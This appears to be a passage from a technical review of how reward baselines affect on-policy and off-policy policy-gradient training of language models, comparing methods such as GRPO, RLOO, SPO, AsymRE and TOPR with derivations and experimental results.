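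Discarding does make a difference for wrong answers. In mixed groups, RLOO penalizes them almost twice as heavily as the ideal advantage would. But 48% of wrong answers occur in all-wrong groups, where their advantage is zero. The heavier penalties in mixed groups offset these zeros, so the average over all groups is 0.52 × (−0.192) = −0.1, exactly the ideal value.

Yang and colleagues' theorem is correct, but it doesn't imply that the policy gradient is biased. They acknowledge that the average error is zero when all groups are included. The excluded groups contribute zero to the gradient, so leaving them out can't change its direction. The identity still holds, and each prompt's expected update without the division is (G − 1)/G times ∇p, whether the prompt is easy or hard. Someone might still want to give hard prompts more weight, but that would change the objective rather than correct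 an estimate.

The proposed fix, HA-DW, compares the group's mean reward with a running average of the model's accuracy. On harder prompts, it increases the weight on right answers and decreases the weight on wrong ones, and on easier prompts it does the reverse. Added to GRPO, it raised the average score on five math benchmarks from 46.5 to 48.7 for Qwen3-4B-Base and from 49.6 to 52.5 for Qwen3-8B-Base. With the 4B model, replacing the running average with a fixed threshold between 0.4 and 0.6 kept more than half of the gain.

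HA-DW also changes how much each prompt counts, so these gains aren't evidence of the bias. Its weights depend only on success rates and on whether an answer is right, so each prompt's expected on-policy update still points along ∇p. If the running average is 0.5, HA-DW raises the weight of a prompt with a success rate of 1/8 or 7/8 by roughly a third relative to an evenly split prompt. It therefore shifts weight toward prompts with very low or very high success rates, much as dividing by s does.

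### What a baseline for each prompt adds

A group baseline compares responses to the same prompt, so it needs at least two of them. A pooled baseline needs only one because it uses rewards from other prompts or from earlier in training. When training is on-policy, pooling doesn't change the direction of the expected gradient, so the choice between the two baselines mainly affects how noisy the gradient estimate is.

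For right-or-wrong rewards, the average squared advantage shows roughly how much noise the reward adds, leaving aside the scores:

| Baseline | Average squared advantage |
|---|---|
| Mean of a large batch | E[p(1 − p)] + Var(p) |
| Exact success rate for each prompt | E[p(1 − p)] |
| Leave-one-out mean of G responses | E[p(1 − p)] × G/(G − 1) |

A separate baseline for each prompt removes Var(p), the variance in success rate p that arises because some prompts are harder than others. The leave-one-out mean also adds noise, because it estimates p from only a few responses. Suppose that half of all responses are right and that success rates have a standard deviation of 0.21 across prompts. The variance of the reward minus the baseline is then 0.25 with the batch mean, 0.206 with the exact success rates, 0.235 with the leave-one-out mean for groups of eight responses, and 0.275 for groups of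 four. With groups of four, the batch mean is therefore less noisy. If the standard deviation is 0.31, the leave-one-out mean is better even with groups of four, at 0.205 against 0.25.

For a fixed total of N responses, larger groups also mean fewer prompts. Zhou and colleagues split the gradient's error into one part from the choice of prompts, one that remains even with perfect baselines, and one from noise in the group mean. With G responses per prompt, the total is proportional to

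$$c_1 G + c_2 + \frac{c_3}{G-1}$$

where c₁ measures how much the gradient varies between prompts and c₃ measures the noise from estimating the baseline. The best group size is 1 + √(c₃/c₁), which doesn't depend on N. *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026) accordingly treats choosing the group size as a matter of estimating the ratio c₃/c₁.

### Experiments with pooled baselines

Ahmadian and colleagues, who brought RLOO to language models in 2024, compared it with REINFORCE using a moving average of all rewards seen in training as the baseline. They found the leave-one-out mean much more effective. But RLOO also averaged the gradient over several responses per prompt, so the baseline wasn't the only reason it did better.

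REINFORCE++ subtracts the mean of the whole batch and divides by its standard deviation. Hu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 20,000 prompts with a reward model. On a chat benchmark, REINFORCE++ with one response per prompt scored 46.7, GRPO with four scored 46.8, and RLOO with four scored 44.6. The difference between GRPO's and RLOO's means can't explain the gap in their scores, which suggests that differences of about two points in this experiment have other causes.

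REINFORCE++ looked much better than GRPO when Hu and colleagues tested overfitting by training on only 30 problems from AIME 2024. GRPO reached 95% on those problems but 0% on AIME 2025, while REINFORCE++ reached 71% and 2.5%. With 16 attempts per problem, GRPO scored 0.4% on AIME 2025 and REINFORCE++ scored 40%. REINFORCE++ pools both the mean and the standard deviation, so this test doesn't show which of them matters.

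Xu and Ding's method, SPO, instead keeps a running estimate of each prompt's success rate and gives less weight to old results when the policy has changed a lot. It subtracts the estimate made before the current response, so the baseline is independent of that response. Subtracting this baseline reduced the variance of the rewards by almost half.

"Single-stream Policy Optimization" (SPO) compares its method with GRPO by training Qwen3-8B to solve math problems with Python, using 2,048 prompts with one response each for SPO and 256 prompts with eight responses each for GRPO. Average accuracy on five competition benchmarks was almost identical, at 56.0 for SPO and 55.7 for GRPO. When the most common of 32 answers counted as the model's answer, SPO scored 63.8 and GRPO 60.4. The baseline isn't the only possible cause of this difference, because SPO also chose prompts of intermediate difficulty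 more often and normalized advantages over the batch.

Their ablation more directly compared a baseline for each prompt with a batch-wide one, using one response per prompt in both cases. It removed the running estimate from the advantage but kept the batch normalization, which subtracts the batch mean. Accuracy on AIME 2025 fell sharply with the batch-wide baseline.

*BASIS* (Gong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) estimates each prompt's success rate from other prompts' rewards in the batch. It weights those rewards using difficulty estimates, which it computes from responses the starting model generated before training. In a test on one partly trained model, BASIS's squared error was 69% lower than that of the batch mean, and also lower than that of GRPO's and RLOO's means with eight responses. RLOO's mean had a larger error than GRPO's because it uses one response fewer. The difference in error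 between these two means doesn't affect training, since they give proportional updates. An estimate's accuracy therefore isn't a reliable guide to its usefulness in training when the estimate includes the response's own reward.

Gong and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B with 512 responses per step and three different losses. Besides GRPO, they used GPG, which omits importance ratios, and GSPO, which uses one ratio for the whole response. The table shows average accuracy on seven math benchmarks:

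| Baseline | Responses per prompt | Steps | GRPO loss | GPG loss | GSPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1 | 300 | 19.2 | 22.7 | 45.8 |
| Batch-wide mean | 1 | 300 | 43.1 | 46.3 | 49.5 |
| BASIS | 1 | 150 | 47.3 | 48.3 | 48.1 |
| Group mean | 8 | 300 | 47.1 | 49.2 | 50.2 |

With the GRPO and GPG losses, most of the improvement over a zero baseline came from subtracting any reasonable average. The group mean added another 4.0 points over the batch-wide mean with GRPO and 2.9 with GPG, even though its runs used 64 prompts per step instead of 512. However, the group-mean runs went through the dataset about once, while the batch-wide runs went through it almost nine times, so repetition may also explain part of the difference.

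BASIS and the batch-wide mean are easier to compare because both used one response for each of 512 prompts. BASIS scored 4.2 points higher than the batch-wide mean with the GRPO loss and 2.0 points higher with the GPG loss, after half as many steps. With the GSPO loss, BASIS scored 1.4 points lower, and even the zero baseline came within five points of the group mean. How much a separate baseline for each prompt helps therefore seems to depend on how the rest of the loss handles noisy updates.

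## What happens in on-policy training when the usual baseline is replaced by another number?

When rewards are 1 and 0 and every update uses fresh responses, the choice of baseline seems to have little effect on single-attempt accuracy. Larger effects appear in experiments that changed the baseline along with something else, such as clipping, length normalization or the weight of each prompt.

### Learning from only right or only wrong answers

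As before, a baseline of 0 means training only on right answers, with a weight of 1, and a baseline of 1 means training only on wrong answers, with a weight of −1.

If the model answers a prompt correctly with probability p, the average scores of right and wrong answers are again ∇p/p and −∇p/(1 − p). With a weight of w₊ on right answers and w₋ on wrong ones, the expected update is

$$p\,w_+\,\frac{\nabla p}{p} \;-\; (1-p)\,w_-\,\frac{\nabla p}{1-p} \;=\; (w_+ - w_-)\,\nabla p$$

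When a correct response earns a reward of 1 and an incorrect one earns 0, the expected update depends only on the gap between their weights. Subtracting a baseline lowers both weights equally, so the gap stays at 1. If a method multiplies the gap by the same factor for every prompt, it changes the step size. If the factor depends on p, the probability of a correct response to the prompt, the method changes how much each prompt counts.

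Individual updates can still differ a great deal. Take a model with one logit per answer and three possible answers, of which X and Y are right and Z is wrong. The table shows how each sample changes the logits of X, Y and Z, in that order, at a step size of 1:

| Sampled answer | Probability | Change with baseline 0 | Change with baseline 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X (right) | 0.3 | +0.7, −0.1, −0.6 | none |
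| Y (right) | 0.1 | −0.3, +0.9, −0.6 | none |
| Z (wrong) | 0.6 | none | +0.3, +0.1, −0.4 |
| Average | | +0.18, +0.06, −0.24 | +0.18, +0.06, −0.24 |

With a baseline of 1, each time the model samples the wrong answer Z, the update raises the probability of both right answers, X and Y. With a baseline of 0, sampling X lowers the probability of Y, even though Y is also right, so luck in the early samples can decide which right answer the model ends up giving. Low baselines produce the same committal behavior in bandits.

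Zhu and colleagues attribute the success of negative-only training to the pattern in the Z row, where penalizing a wrong token raises the alternatives in proportion to their current probabilities. They argue that this preserves what the model already knows. But the bottom row shows that positive-only training has the same effect on average. With either baseline, the average update raises X's logit three times as much as Y's, so the more common right answer becomes more likely relative to the rarer one.

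### Two experiments that seem to disagree

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, ran GRPO on science problems with baselines of 0 (positive-only training), 1 (negative-only training) and the group mean (standard GRPO). They made one update per batch, so the importance ratios were all 1 and clipping had no effect. They also removed the division by response length. All three baselines led to about the same Pass@1 and leveled off in a similar way, whether they trained on 8 problems or 1,024.

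With 8 problems, each appeared eight times in a batch and so had 64 responses per update, which meant sampling luck could have little effect. With 1,024 problems, each had only eight responses per update, but the result was the same. The comparison between baselines of 0 and 1 is cleaner than the comparison with GRPO. Rahman and colleagues call the zero-baseline version equivalent to REINFORCE, which is true only if it omits GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation.

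Zhu and colleagues, by contrast, found learning from wrong answers alone surprisingly effective. The two designs differed in several ways:

| | Science experiment (Rahman) | Math experiment (Zhu) |
|---|---|---|
| Training problems | 8 or 1,024 | 7,500 |
| Responses sampled per batch | 512 | 8,192 |
| Updates per batch | 1 | 4 |
| Clipping | no effect | can take effect after the first update |
| Division by response length | no | yes |
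| KL penalty | 0.001 | 0.001 for GRPO, none for positive-only or negative-only |
| Entropy bonus | none | 0.0001 |
| Measure | Pass@1 | Pass@1 to Pass@256 |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, negative-only training scored slightly higher than positive-only training at Pass@1 on MATH, but slightly lower on AIME 2025 and AMC 2023 (60.9 versus 62.6 on AMC 2023). These gaps are about as small as those in the science experiment. The clear advantage of negative-only training was at Pass@256, where Rahman and colleagues did not compare the two methods.

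The results for Qwen3-4B are harder to reconcile. Zhu and colleagues trained this model in its non-thinking mode, which omits its usual long reasoning. On MATH, negative-only training reached a Pass@1 of 94.0 and GRPO reached 93.9, close to the 94.5 that the model scores in its thinking mode. Positive-only training did not improve the model and significantly lowered Pass@k on MATH and AMC 2023.

Length normalization could explain this difference. Dividing each response's score by its length |y| gives the two methods different objectives, even on-policy. Positive-only training raises the average of R/|y|, so short right answers count for more than long ones. Negative-only training lowers the average of (1 − R)/|y|, so long wrong answers are penalized less than short ones. Positive-only training may have failed to recover the model's long reasoning because it favored short answers, and negative-only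 training may have benefited from favoring longer ones. This is a conjecture, but it fits other reports that negative-only training lengthens responses.

Clipping may also have contributed. With a clip range of 0.2, positive-only training stops raising a token's probability once it reaches 1.2 times its value when the batch was sampled. A token that starts at 0.01 can therefore rise only to about 0.012, while one that starts at 0.5 can rise to 0.6. This limits reinforcement most for rare correct answers. Negative-only training is limited by the lower clipping bound instead.

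The switch from GRPO to negative-only training also changed more than the baseline. Zhu and colleagues turned off advantage normalization and dropped the KL penalty, which they found gave better results. They also trained on fewer responses per batch because they left out the correct ones. If the loss averages over only the remaining responses, the average gradient grows. At 75% accuracy, it would be 4 times as large for negative-only training and 1.33 times as large for positive-only training, although Adam would cancel much of the effect on step size.

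### Is negative-only training stable?

Zhu and colleagues report that performance declined noticeably when negative-only training continued for hundreds of updates. Their weighted method, which also gives right answers a small positive weight, did not have this problem. Rahman and colleagues trained for 496 updates and report no such failure, but they kept a small KL penalty.

*AGPO* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) attributes the slow progress and possible instability of negative-only training to the lack of a baseline that reduces variance. Negative-only training does have a baseline of 1, but this is a poor estimate of the reward on hard prompts. At a success rate of p = 0.1, the average squared advantage is 0.9 with a baseline of 1 and 0.09 with the exact success rate as the baseline. At p = 0.9, the two values are 0.1 and 0.09. If right and wrong answers have scores of similar size, negative-only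 training should therefore be noisiest when the model is weak.

AGPO combines a group-relative advantage with a fixed extra penalty on wrong answers. For rewards of +1 and −1, the advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \delta^2}} - \mathbf{1}[r_i < 0]$$

where μ and σ are the group's mean and standard deviation, δ limits the effect of a small σ, and the last term equals 1 for wrong answers and 0 for right ones. The penalty widens the gap between the weights by 1 for every prompt. In large groups, the gap becomes 1 + 2/√(4p(1 − p) + δ²), so AGPO takes larger steps and makes the prompts' weights more equal. It also learns from groups in which every answer is wrong, where the group-relative term is zero. Xu and colleagues report better accuracy and Pass@k on five math benchmarks, but these gains can't be credited to a change of baseline alone.

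### Separating successes, failures and difficulty

Decugis and colleagues use their totals of positive and negative weight on each prompt to separate the effects of the balance between the two totals, the difficulty of the prompts that receive the most weight, and the overall scale. They tested this with asynchronous training on competitive programming, so their results are only indirect evidence about on-policy training.

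One way to vary the balance between right and wrong answers is to keep the group-mean advantage for right answers and divide the advantage of wrong answers by a constant δ. At δ = 0.5, right answers get a weight of 1 − p and wrong answers get −2p. The gap between these weights is 1 + p, so this version also gives easy prompts up to twice as much weight as hard ones. It is equivalent to raising the baseline from p to 2p/(1 + p) and then multiplying the advantages by 1 + p. Another variant, Power α = 2, keeps the group mean as the baseline and multiplies every advantage by 1 − p, up to a constant factor. This changes only the relative weights of the prompts, giving more weight to hard ones.

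The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of programming problems:

| Method | Pass@1 | Pass@10 | Pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 29.4 | 45.3 | 55.8 |
| GRPO | 37.4 | 53.6 | 62.5 |
| Doubled penalties (δ = 0.5) | 35.7 | 51.8 | 60.5 |
| More weight on hard prompts (Power α = 2) | 40.3 | 56.6 | 66.0 |

Doubling the penalties made little difference relative to the reported standard deviations of about two points at Pass@1. Putting more weight on hard prompts helped more, especially at Pass@100. But with a 32-billion-parameter model, Power α = 2 scored 61.2 at Pass@1, below GRPO's 62.0, so this gain may depend on the model.

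GRPO's eight-point lead over REINFORCE seems to conflict with the science experiment, but the samples came from a slightly older policy, which can make the expected gradient depend on the baseline. It is also unclear whether the REINFORCE run used rewards of 1 and 0 or +1 and −1, which correspond to different baselines.

Decugis and colleagues found that favoring successes made entropy collapse, while favoring failures preserved entropy and sped up early learning. They explain this with a formula for the change in entropy H per update:

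$$\Delta H \approx \eta\big[(m_S - m_F)H - \mathrm{Cov}(A, \log\pi)\big]$$

where η is the learning rate, and m_S and m_F are the total weights on successes and failures. The first term has the wrong sign for their explanation, because it predicts that favoring successes raises entropy. It also shouldn't be there in on-policy training, where a baseline has no expected first-order effect on entropy. The term comes from an approximation that loses this property. Their measurements of entropy may still be right, but they need another explanation, such as sampling luck or outdated samples.

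Favoring failures caused a different problem. The change in the model's output layer became close to *rank one*, meaning it consisted almost entirely of multiples of a single pattern. The leading pattern accounted for 78–96% of the change, by a squared measure, compared with about 61% in balanced training. Decugis and colleagues suggest that wrong answers differ so much that their contributions largely cancel, leaving only what they share. The model's solutions also eventually became less diverse, even though the model had high entropy.

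The methods compared also differed in gradient size, which ranged from 0.04 to 2.82 times that of GRPO. The comparison of how fast entropy fell used learning rates adjusted to compensate. This adjustment suits plain gradient steps, but Adam already cancels most constant rescaling of the gradient, so with Adam the adjustment could introduce a new difference in step size.

### Graded rewards and near misses

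Subtracting the group mean can give a wrong answer a positive advantage when rewards are graded, though not when they are only 1 and 0. In *CoRPO*, Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B to rate pairs of candidate solutions, one right and one wrong. The reward was 1 or 0.5 for rating the right solution higher, and −1 or −2 otherwise. In one group with a mean of −1.125, a failed response with a reward of −1 had an advantage of +0.125. In one early training batch, 18% of responses were failures with positive advantages.

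CoRPO prevents this by setting the baseline to the group mean or a correctness threshold, whichever is larger. The threshold is 0 for this task, so the same response now has an advantage of −1. Once the model does well enough on a prompt for the group mean to exceed 0, CoRPO works like GRPO.

Garg and colleagues argue that this stops training from reinforcing failures. But a negative advantage doesn't ensure that a response becomes less likely. Suppose a model with one logit per response has the following probabilities, so that its mean reward is −1.4:

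| Reward | Probability | Weight with the mean as baseline | Weight with baseline 0 | Average change in logit, either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.6 | −0.6 | −2 | −0.36 |
| −1 | 0.3 | +0.4 | −1 | +0.12 |
| +1 | 0.1 | +2.4 | +1 | +0.24 |

With a baseline of 0, every sample of the middle response pushes its logit down. The logit still rises on average, because the model samples the worst response more often and each of those samples produces a larger push down on the worst response. With any baseline, maximizing the average reward means preferring a reward of −1 to a reward of −2. To stop the model from learning to prefer near misses, a developer has to change the rewards, for example by giving every failure the same reward.

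The higher baseline adds noise. In this example, the average squared weight is 0.84 when the baseline is the mean and 2.8 when it is 0. That may be one reason CoRPO learned more slowly at first. Halfway through training on code, CoRPO scored 75.6 at Pass@16 on hard coding problems, compared with 87.0 for GRPO. By the end, CoRPO scored 80.9 and GRPO scored 81.7.

Garg and colleagues made one update per batch and used no KL penalty, so their comparison is close to a pure test of the baseline. The final differences were small. The table shows the percentage of pairs judged correctly, averaged over 16 attempts:

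| Training data | Test data | GRPO | CoRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Code | 67.1 | 65.5 |
| Code | Math | 60.2 | 61.7 |
| Math | Math | 63.0 | 61.5 |
| Math | Code | 47.0 | 47.2 |

CoRPO did slightly worse on the kind of problem it trained on and the same or slightly better on the kind it didn't train on. The test sets contained only 157 math examples and 196 coding examples, so these differences could easily be noise. If the improvement is real, less committal updates could explain it. Garg and colleagues also found that GRPO mainly reinforced correct answers that were already likely, while CoRPO reinforced likely and unlikely ones more evenly.

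The CoRPO experiment also discarded groups in which every response earned the same reward. This is harmless when the baseline is the group mean, because such groups contribute nothing, but it matters with a fixed baseline. If every response in a group earns −2, CoRPO would make all of them less likely, and discarding the group removes that update. When 90% of responses to a prompt earn −2, 43% of groups of eight contain only such responses and are discarded. The experiment therefore also reduced CoRPO's weight on the prompts where the model failed most.

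### Medians and quantiles

*MC-GRPO* (Kim, 2026) replaces the group mean with the median to make training with very small groups more reliable. One unusually high reward can pull a small group's mean above the reward of a decent response, which flips the sign of that response's advantage. Kim measured how often signs flip by comparing the advantage signs in small groups with those calculated from 128 responses. The median produced fewer flips than the mean, especially in groups of two and four.

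Kim also trained Qwen3-1.7B on the GSM8K math problems while flipping the sign of randomly chosen advantages, and accuracy fell as the share of flipped advantages rose. This test is harsher than ordinary baseline noise because it flips large advantages as often as small ones, whereas baseline noise mostly flips advantages that are already close to zero.

MC-GRPO samples one extra response so that the group has a middle value, then leaves that response out of the update. Its accuracy on GSM8K, again with Qwen3-1.7B, was:

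| Responses used in the update | GRPO | MC-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.9 | 83.5 |
| 4 | 81.3 | 84.0 |
| 8 | 84.5 | 84.6 |

The extra response explains some of this improvement. If rewards are 1 or 0 and each response is right with probability p, a group of two contains both right and wrong answers with probability 2p(1 − p), and a group of three with probability 3p(1 − p), so 1.5 times as many groups are useful. But MC-GRPO with three responses also beat GRPO with four, so the extra response can't explain all of the improvement.

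Kim also replaces the standard deviation with the *median absolute deviation*, the median distance of the rewards from their own median, so the experiment changes the scale as well as the baseline. If rewards are only 1 or 0, this deviation is always zero in a group of odd size, because more than half the rewards equal the median. The size of the advantages then depends entirely on the small constant that prevents division by zero. The training rewards may have had more than two levels, though, since Kim's illustration includes a reward of 0.5.

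The median also shifts weight away from prompts of medium difficulty, even without any rescaling. A response's own reward can decide the median, so in a group of three with rewards of 1 or 0, the expected update is (1 − 2p(1 − p))∇p, where p is the probability of a reward of 1. The multiplier is 0.5 at p = 0.5 and 0.82 at p = 0.1, whereas the group mean gives 2/3 for every prompt.

This effect fades in larger groups, which matters for the quantile baseline of Wu and colleagues. They describe their method as replacing GRPO's prompt weight of √(p(1 − p)) with √(p/(1 − p)) on hard prompts and √((1 − p)/p) on easy ones. The formulas differ because GRPO's weight multiplies the difference between the average scores of right and wrong answers, while theirs multiplies only one of those averages. Both methods divide by the standard deviation, so in large groups the weights of right and wrong answers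 differ by 1/√(p(1 − p)) in both, and the expected on-policy update is the same.

The quantile baseline changes which responses contribute to the update. With K = 0.4, about 80% of responses had an advantage of zero. This doesn't necessarily reduce noise, since the remaining responses have larger advantages. At p = 0.5, before division by the standard deviation, the average squared advantage is 0.5 with this baseline and 0.25 with the exact success rate. The gain in Pass@1 on AIME 2024 therefore needs another explanation, such as less committal updates on easy prompts, clipping, or slightly outdated samples.

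## Why does the baseline's value change the result when another policy produced the data?

With on-policy samples, a baseline drops out of the expected update because the scores average to zero. If a different policy μ generated the samples and the loss doesn't correct for this with importance ratios, the scores no longer average to zero. The baseline multiplies that average, so its value affects the policy that training produces.

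### Lowering the baseline adds imitation

With samples from μ and no importance ratios, the expected update is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[(R-b)\,\nabla\log\pi(y|x)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[R\,\nabla\log\pi(y|x)\big] - b\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y|x)\big]$$

The cancellation in the on-policy proof fails here, because averaging weights each score by μ(y|x) instead of π(y|x). The average in the last term is the gradient that supervised fine-tuning on μ's samples would follow. It also equals the negative gradient of a KL divergence:

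$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y|x)\big] = -\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi)$$

Lowering the baseline by δ therefore adds δ times the gradient of imitating μ. Raising it by δ subtracts the same amount, which pushes the model away from all of μ's responses, good and bad.

This explains why, in the two-answer model, a baseline of 0.5 raised the average gradient from 0.05 to 0.25 when nine in ten answers in the dataset were wrong. The higher baseline helps because the dataset's answers are worse than the model's own. Their average score is −0.4, so the baseline adds 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 to the average gradient.

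Two papers from 2025 give versions of this decomposition. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) rewrites REINFORCE with a baseline β below the group mean as ordinary group-mean REINFORCE plus a term, weighted by β, that rewards imitation of the old policy. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) starts from a baseline of zero. A negative baseline then acts as a KL penalty that pulls the model toward μ, and a positive baseline pushes it away.

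KL(μ‖π) becomes large when π gives very little probability to responses that μ often produces, so the imitation term mainly keeps those responses from becoming very unlikely. When π equals μ, the divergence and its gradient are both zero. In practice μ is usually an older copy of the model, so the baseline has no effect on the expected update right after the trainer refreshes that copy. The effect grows as the model moves away from the copy.

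### The limit policy

Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, work out where this update leads if μ stays fixed. They call the method AsymRE. Their theory covers a policy with one logit per response, trained on a single prompt. If R_μ is the average reward of μ's samples, the expected change in a response's logit is proportional to

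$$\mu(y)\big(R(y)-b\big) - (R_\mu - b)\,\pi(y)$$

The first part stays constant while μ is fixed. In on-policy training, the policy samples a bad response less often as its probability falls, so the updates against it weaken. Here μ keeps producing that response at the same rate.

The second part depends on the current policy. If b is below R_μ, this part pushes responses down, and more strongly the more likely they are. If b equals R_μ, the second part is zero. If b is above R_μ, its sign flips, and it pushes responses that are already likely further up.

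With b below R_μ, Arnal and colleagues prove that a policy trained with small enough steps converges to

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\max\big(0,\ \mu(y)(R(y)-b) - \tau\big)}{R_\mu - b}$$

where τ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This limit doesn't depend on where training started. With b equal to R_μ, all the probability goes to the response with the largest value of μ(y)(R(y) − b), and tied responses share it in their starting proportions. With b above R_μ, the outcome depends on the starting policy and is almost always a single response.

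For example, suppose μ gives three responses probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 1. The average reward under μ is 0.5.

| Baseline | μ(y)(R(y) − b) | τ | Limit policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0.3, 0.2 | 0 | 0, 0.6, 0.4 |
| 0.4 | −0.2, 0.18, 0.12 | 0.1 | 0, 0.8, 0.2 |
| 0.5 | −0.25, 0.15, 0.10 | – | 0, 1, 0 |

With a baseline of 0, the model copies μ's correct responses in their original proportions. The third response is as good as the second, but as the baseline rises, it loses probability and then disappears, only because μ produced it less often.

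Arnal and colleagues describe a phase transition at R_μ, where the number of surviving responses suddenly drops, usually to one. By their formula, the drop is steep but not quite instantaneous. In this example, the third response is already gone at a baseline of about 0.44. In general, only one response survives once R_μ − b is smaller than the gap between the two largest values of μ(y)(R(y) − b), but the brake disappears only when b reaches R_μ.

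All three limit policies in the table always answer correctly, so they differ only in diversity. With graded rewards, a high baseline can also lower the policy's reward. Yao and colleagues give an example with rewards of 0, 0.8 and 1, which μ samples with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. If the baseline is the average reward, 0.58, the values of μ(y)(R(y) − b) are −0.174, 0.132 and 0.042, so the policy converges to always giving the second response, even though the third has a higher reward. The limit formula gives the third response some probability only if the baseline is below 0.4.

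### Refreshing the behavior policy

A trainer who periodically copies the current model into μ gets a sequence of such problems. Arnal and colleagues analyze an idealized version, in which each round runs until the policy reaches its limit and that limit becomes the next μ. They prove that if b is below the first μ's average reward, the average never falls from one round to the next, and the policy eventually concentrates on the best of the responses that survived the first round. The best response overall survives the first round only if b is below some threshold, which can be well under R_μ and is 0.4 in Yao and colleagues' example.

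It's also possible to set the baseline too low. If no response earns less than b, the average reward after one round is

$$R_\mu + \frac{\mathrm{Var}_\mu(R)}{R_\mu - b}$$

so the gain shrinks as b falls. In the same example, the best response overtakes the second-best after 9 rounds with a baseline of 0 and after 18 rounds with a baseline of −1. With a baseline of 0.4 or more, it never does.

Arnal and colleagues tested the theory in a bandit with 100 arms, whose average rewards they drew at random between 0 and 1. The behavior policy strongly favored some arms and earned 0.54 on average. In a single long round, raising the baseline toward 0.54 mostly improved the final policy. Its average reward reached at most about 0.89, compared with 0.999 for the best arm. Once the baseline passed 0.54, the policy ended up choosing only one arm.

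The next experiment ran for 40 rounds of 500 steps each. Policies with baselines below 0.54 kept improving, while those with baselines of 0.54 or higher stayed stuck on a suboptimal arm. Baselines of 0.525 and 0.54 ended up worse than baselines of 0.5 or less, even though a high baseline had looked good in the single round.

### AsymRE on language models

For a language model, R_μ differs from prompt to prompt. With rewards of +1 and −1, a fixed baseline of 0 is too high for any prompt that μ solves less than half the time. Arnal and colleagues therefore set the baseline relative to the mean reward of the eight responses they sampled for each prompt. They used no importance ratios, clipping or KL penalty.

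A small shift in the baseline can have a large effect on hard prompts. If one response in eight is right, the group mean is −0.75, and the weights are +1.75 on the right response and −0.25 on each wrong one. Lowering the baseline by 0.1 changes them to +1.85 and −0.15, which weakens the push against each wrong response by 40%.

(RLOO's leave-one-out mean has the same critical point, since its advantages differ from the group mean's only by a constant factor.)

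The main experiments trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on MATH and refreshed μ only every 250 steps. Raising the baseline improved training accuracy and, less strongly, test accuracy, as long as the baseline stayed below the group mean. Both accuracies collapsed when the baseline was at or above the group mean. The collapse came sooner with higher baselines, and only near the end of training when the baseline equaled the group mean. Entropy also fell faster with higher baselines.

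The collapse at the group mean came so late that it could have been bad luck, so Arnal and colleagues trained Llama 8B seven times with the group mean and seven times with a baseline 0.1 lower. All seven runs with the group mean collapsed, while the runs with the lower baseline were more stable. The lower baseline also led to faster learning and higher final accuracy than GRPO with both models, though Arnal and colleagues say this comparison needs more testing. They report similar results on a larger set of competition problems and with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

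The theory predicts where the collapse happens better than it predicts what the collapse looks like. With rewards of +1 and −1 and the mean as the baseline, μ(y)(R(y) − b) is positive for every right answer and negative for every wrong one. A policy with a separate logit for each response would lose all its diversity and end up always giving the most common right answer, so its training accuracy would be perfect. The language models' training accuracy fell instead.

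The likely cause, which the theory leaves out, is that a language model uses the same parameters for every prompt and response. Arnal and colleagues suggest that the model needs diversity to handle many different problems. Another possibility is that the loss continually pushes down the log-probabilities of failures, which have no lower limit. In the example with a baseline of 0.4, the wrong response's logit keeps falling forever relative to the others. This does no harm when each response has its own logit, because the response's probability approaches zero, but with shared parameters it can damage everything else the model writes.

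### Does a low baseline just ignore failures?

Le Roux and colleagues object that a lower baseline makes training more stable but gives up what the model could learn from its failures. As long as any response has a negative weight, the loss can fall without limit as that response's log-probability goes to minus infinity. Preventing this requires a baseline as low as the lowest reward. With rewards of +1 and −1, that baseline is −1, which gives every wrong answer a weight of zero.

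This doesn't contradict the convergence theorem. When b is between the lowest reward and R_μ, the probabilities converge while some log-probabilities keep falling. Whether that matters depends on the model and on how long it trains before the next refresh.

Their own experiments suggest that it can matter. They trained Llama 3 8B on GSM8K in a single pass over solutions that the starting model had generated. Plain REINFORCE, with rewards of +1 and −1 and no baseline, improved at first and then collapsed, and by the end most of its output contained no readable answer. About two-thirds of the solutions were correct, so the average reward was about 0.33, well above the implied baseline of 0. Having a baseline below the dataset's average evidently didn't prevent the collapse. However, a baseline of 0 would still have been above R_μ on the hardest prompts, so this isn't a test of AsymRE, which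 adjusts to each prompt.

Le Roux and colleagues propose a method called TOPR, which lets the push against a failure fade as the model moves away from it. The weights on the score are

$$w(y) = \begin{cases} R(y) & \text{if } R(y) \ge 0 \\ \min\!\big(1,\ \pi(y|x)/\mu(y|x)\big)\,R(y) & \text{if } R(y) < 0 \end{cases}$$

If a wrong response has become a tenth as likely as it was under μ, its weight falls to a tenth. This restores an effect of on-policy training, where wrong responses contribute less as they become less likely because they are sampled less often. Le Roux and colleagues prove that the loss then has a lower limit. Right responses are not weighted by the importance ratio, so the model can still learn quickly from a good response that it now rarely produces.

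On GSM8K, TOPR did better than plain REINFORCE, PPO and DPO. PPO made little progress because most of the data soon fell outside its clipping range. Training TOPR on only the correct solutions was also stable but gave much lower accuracy, which supports the claim that incorrect solutions contain useful information.

### With tapering, the best baseline is high

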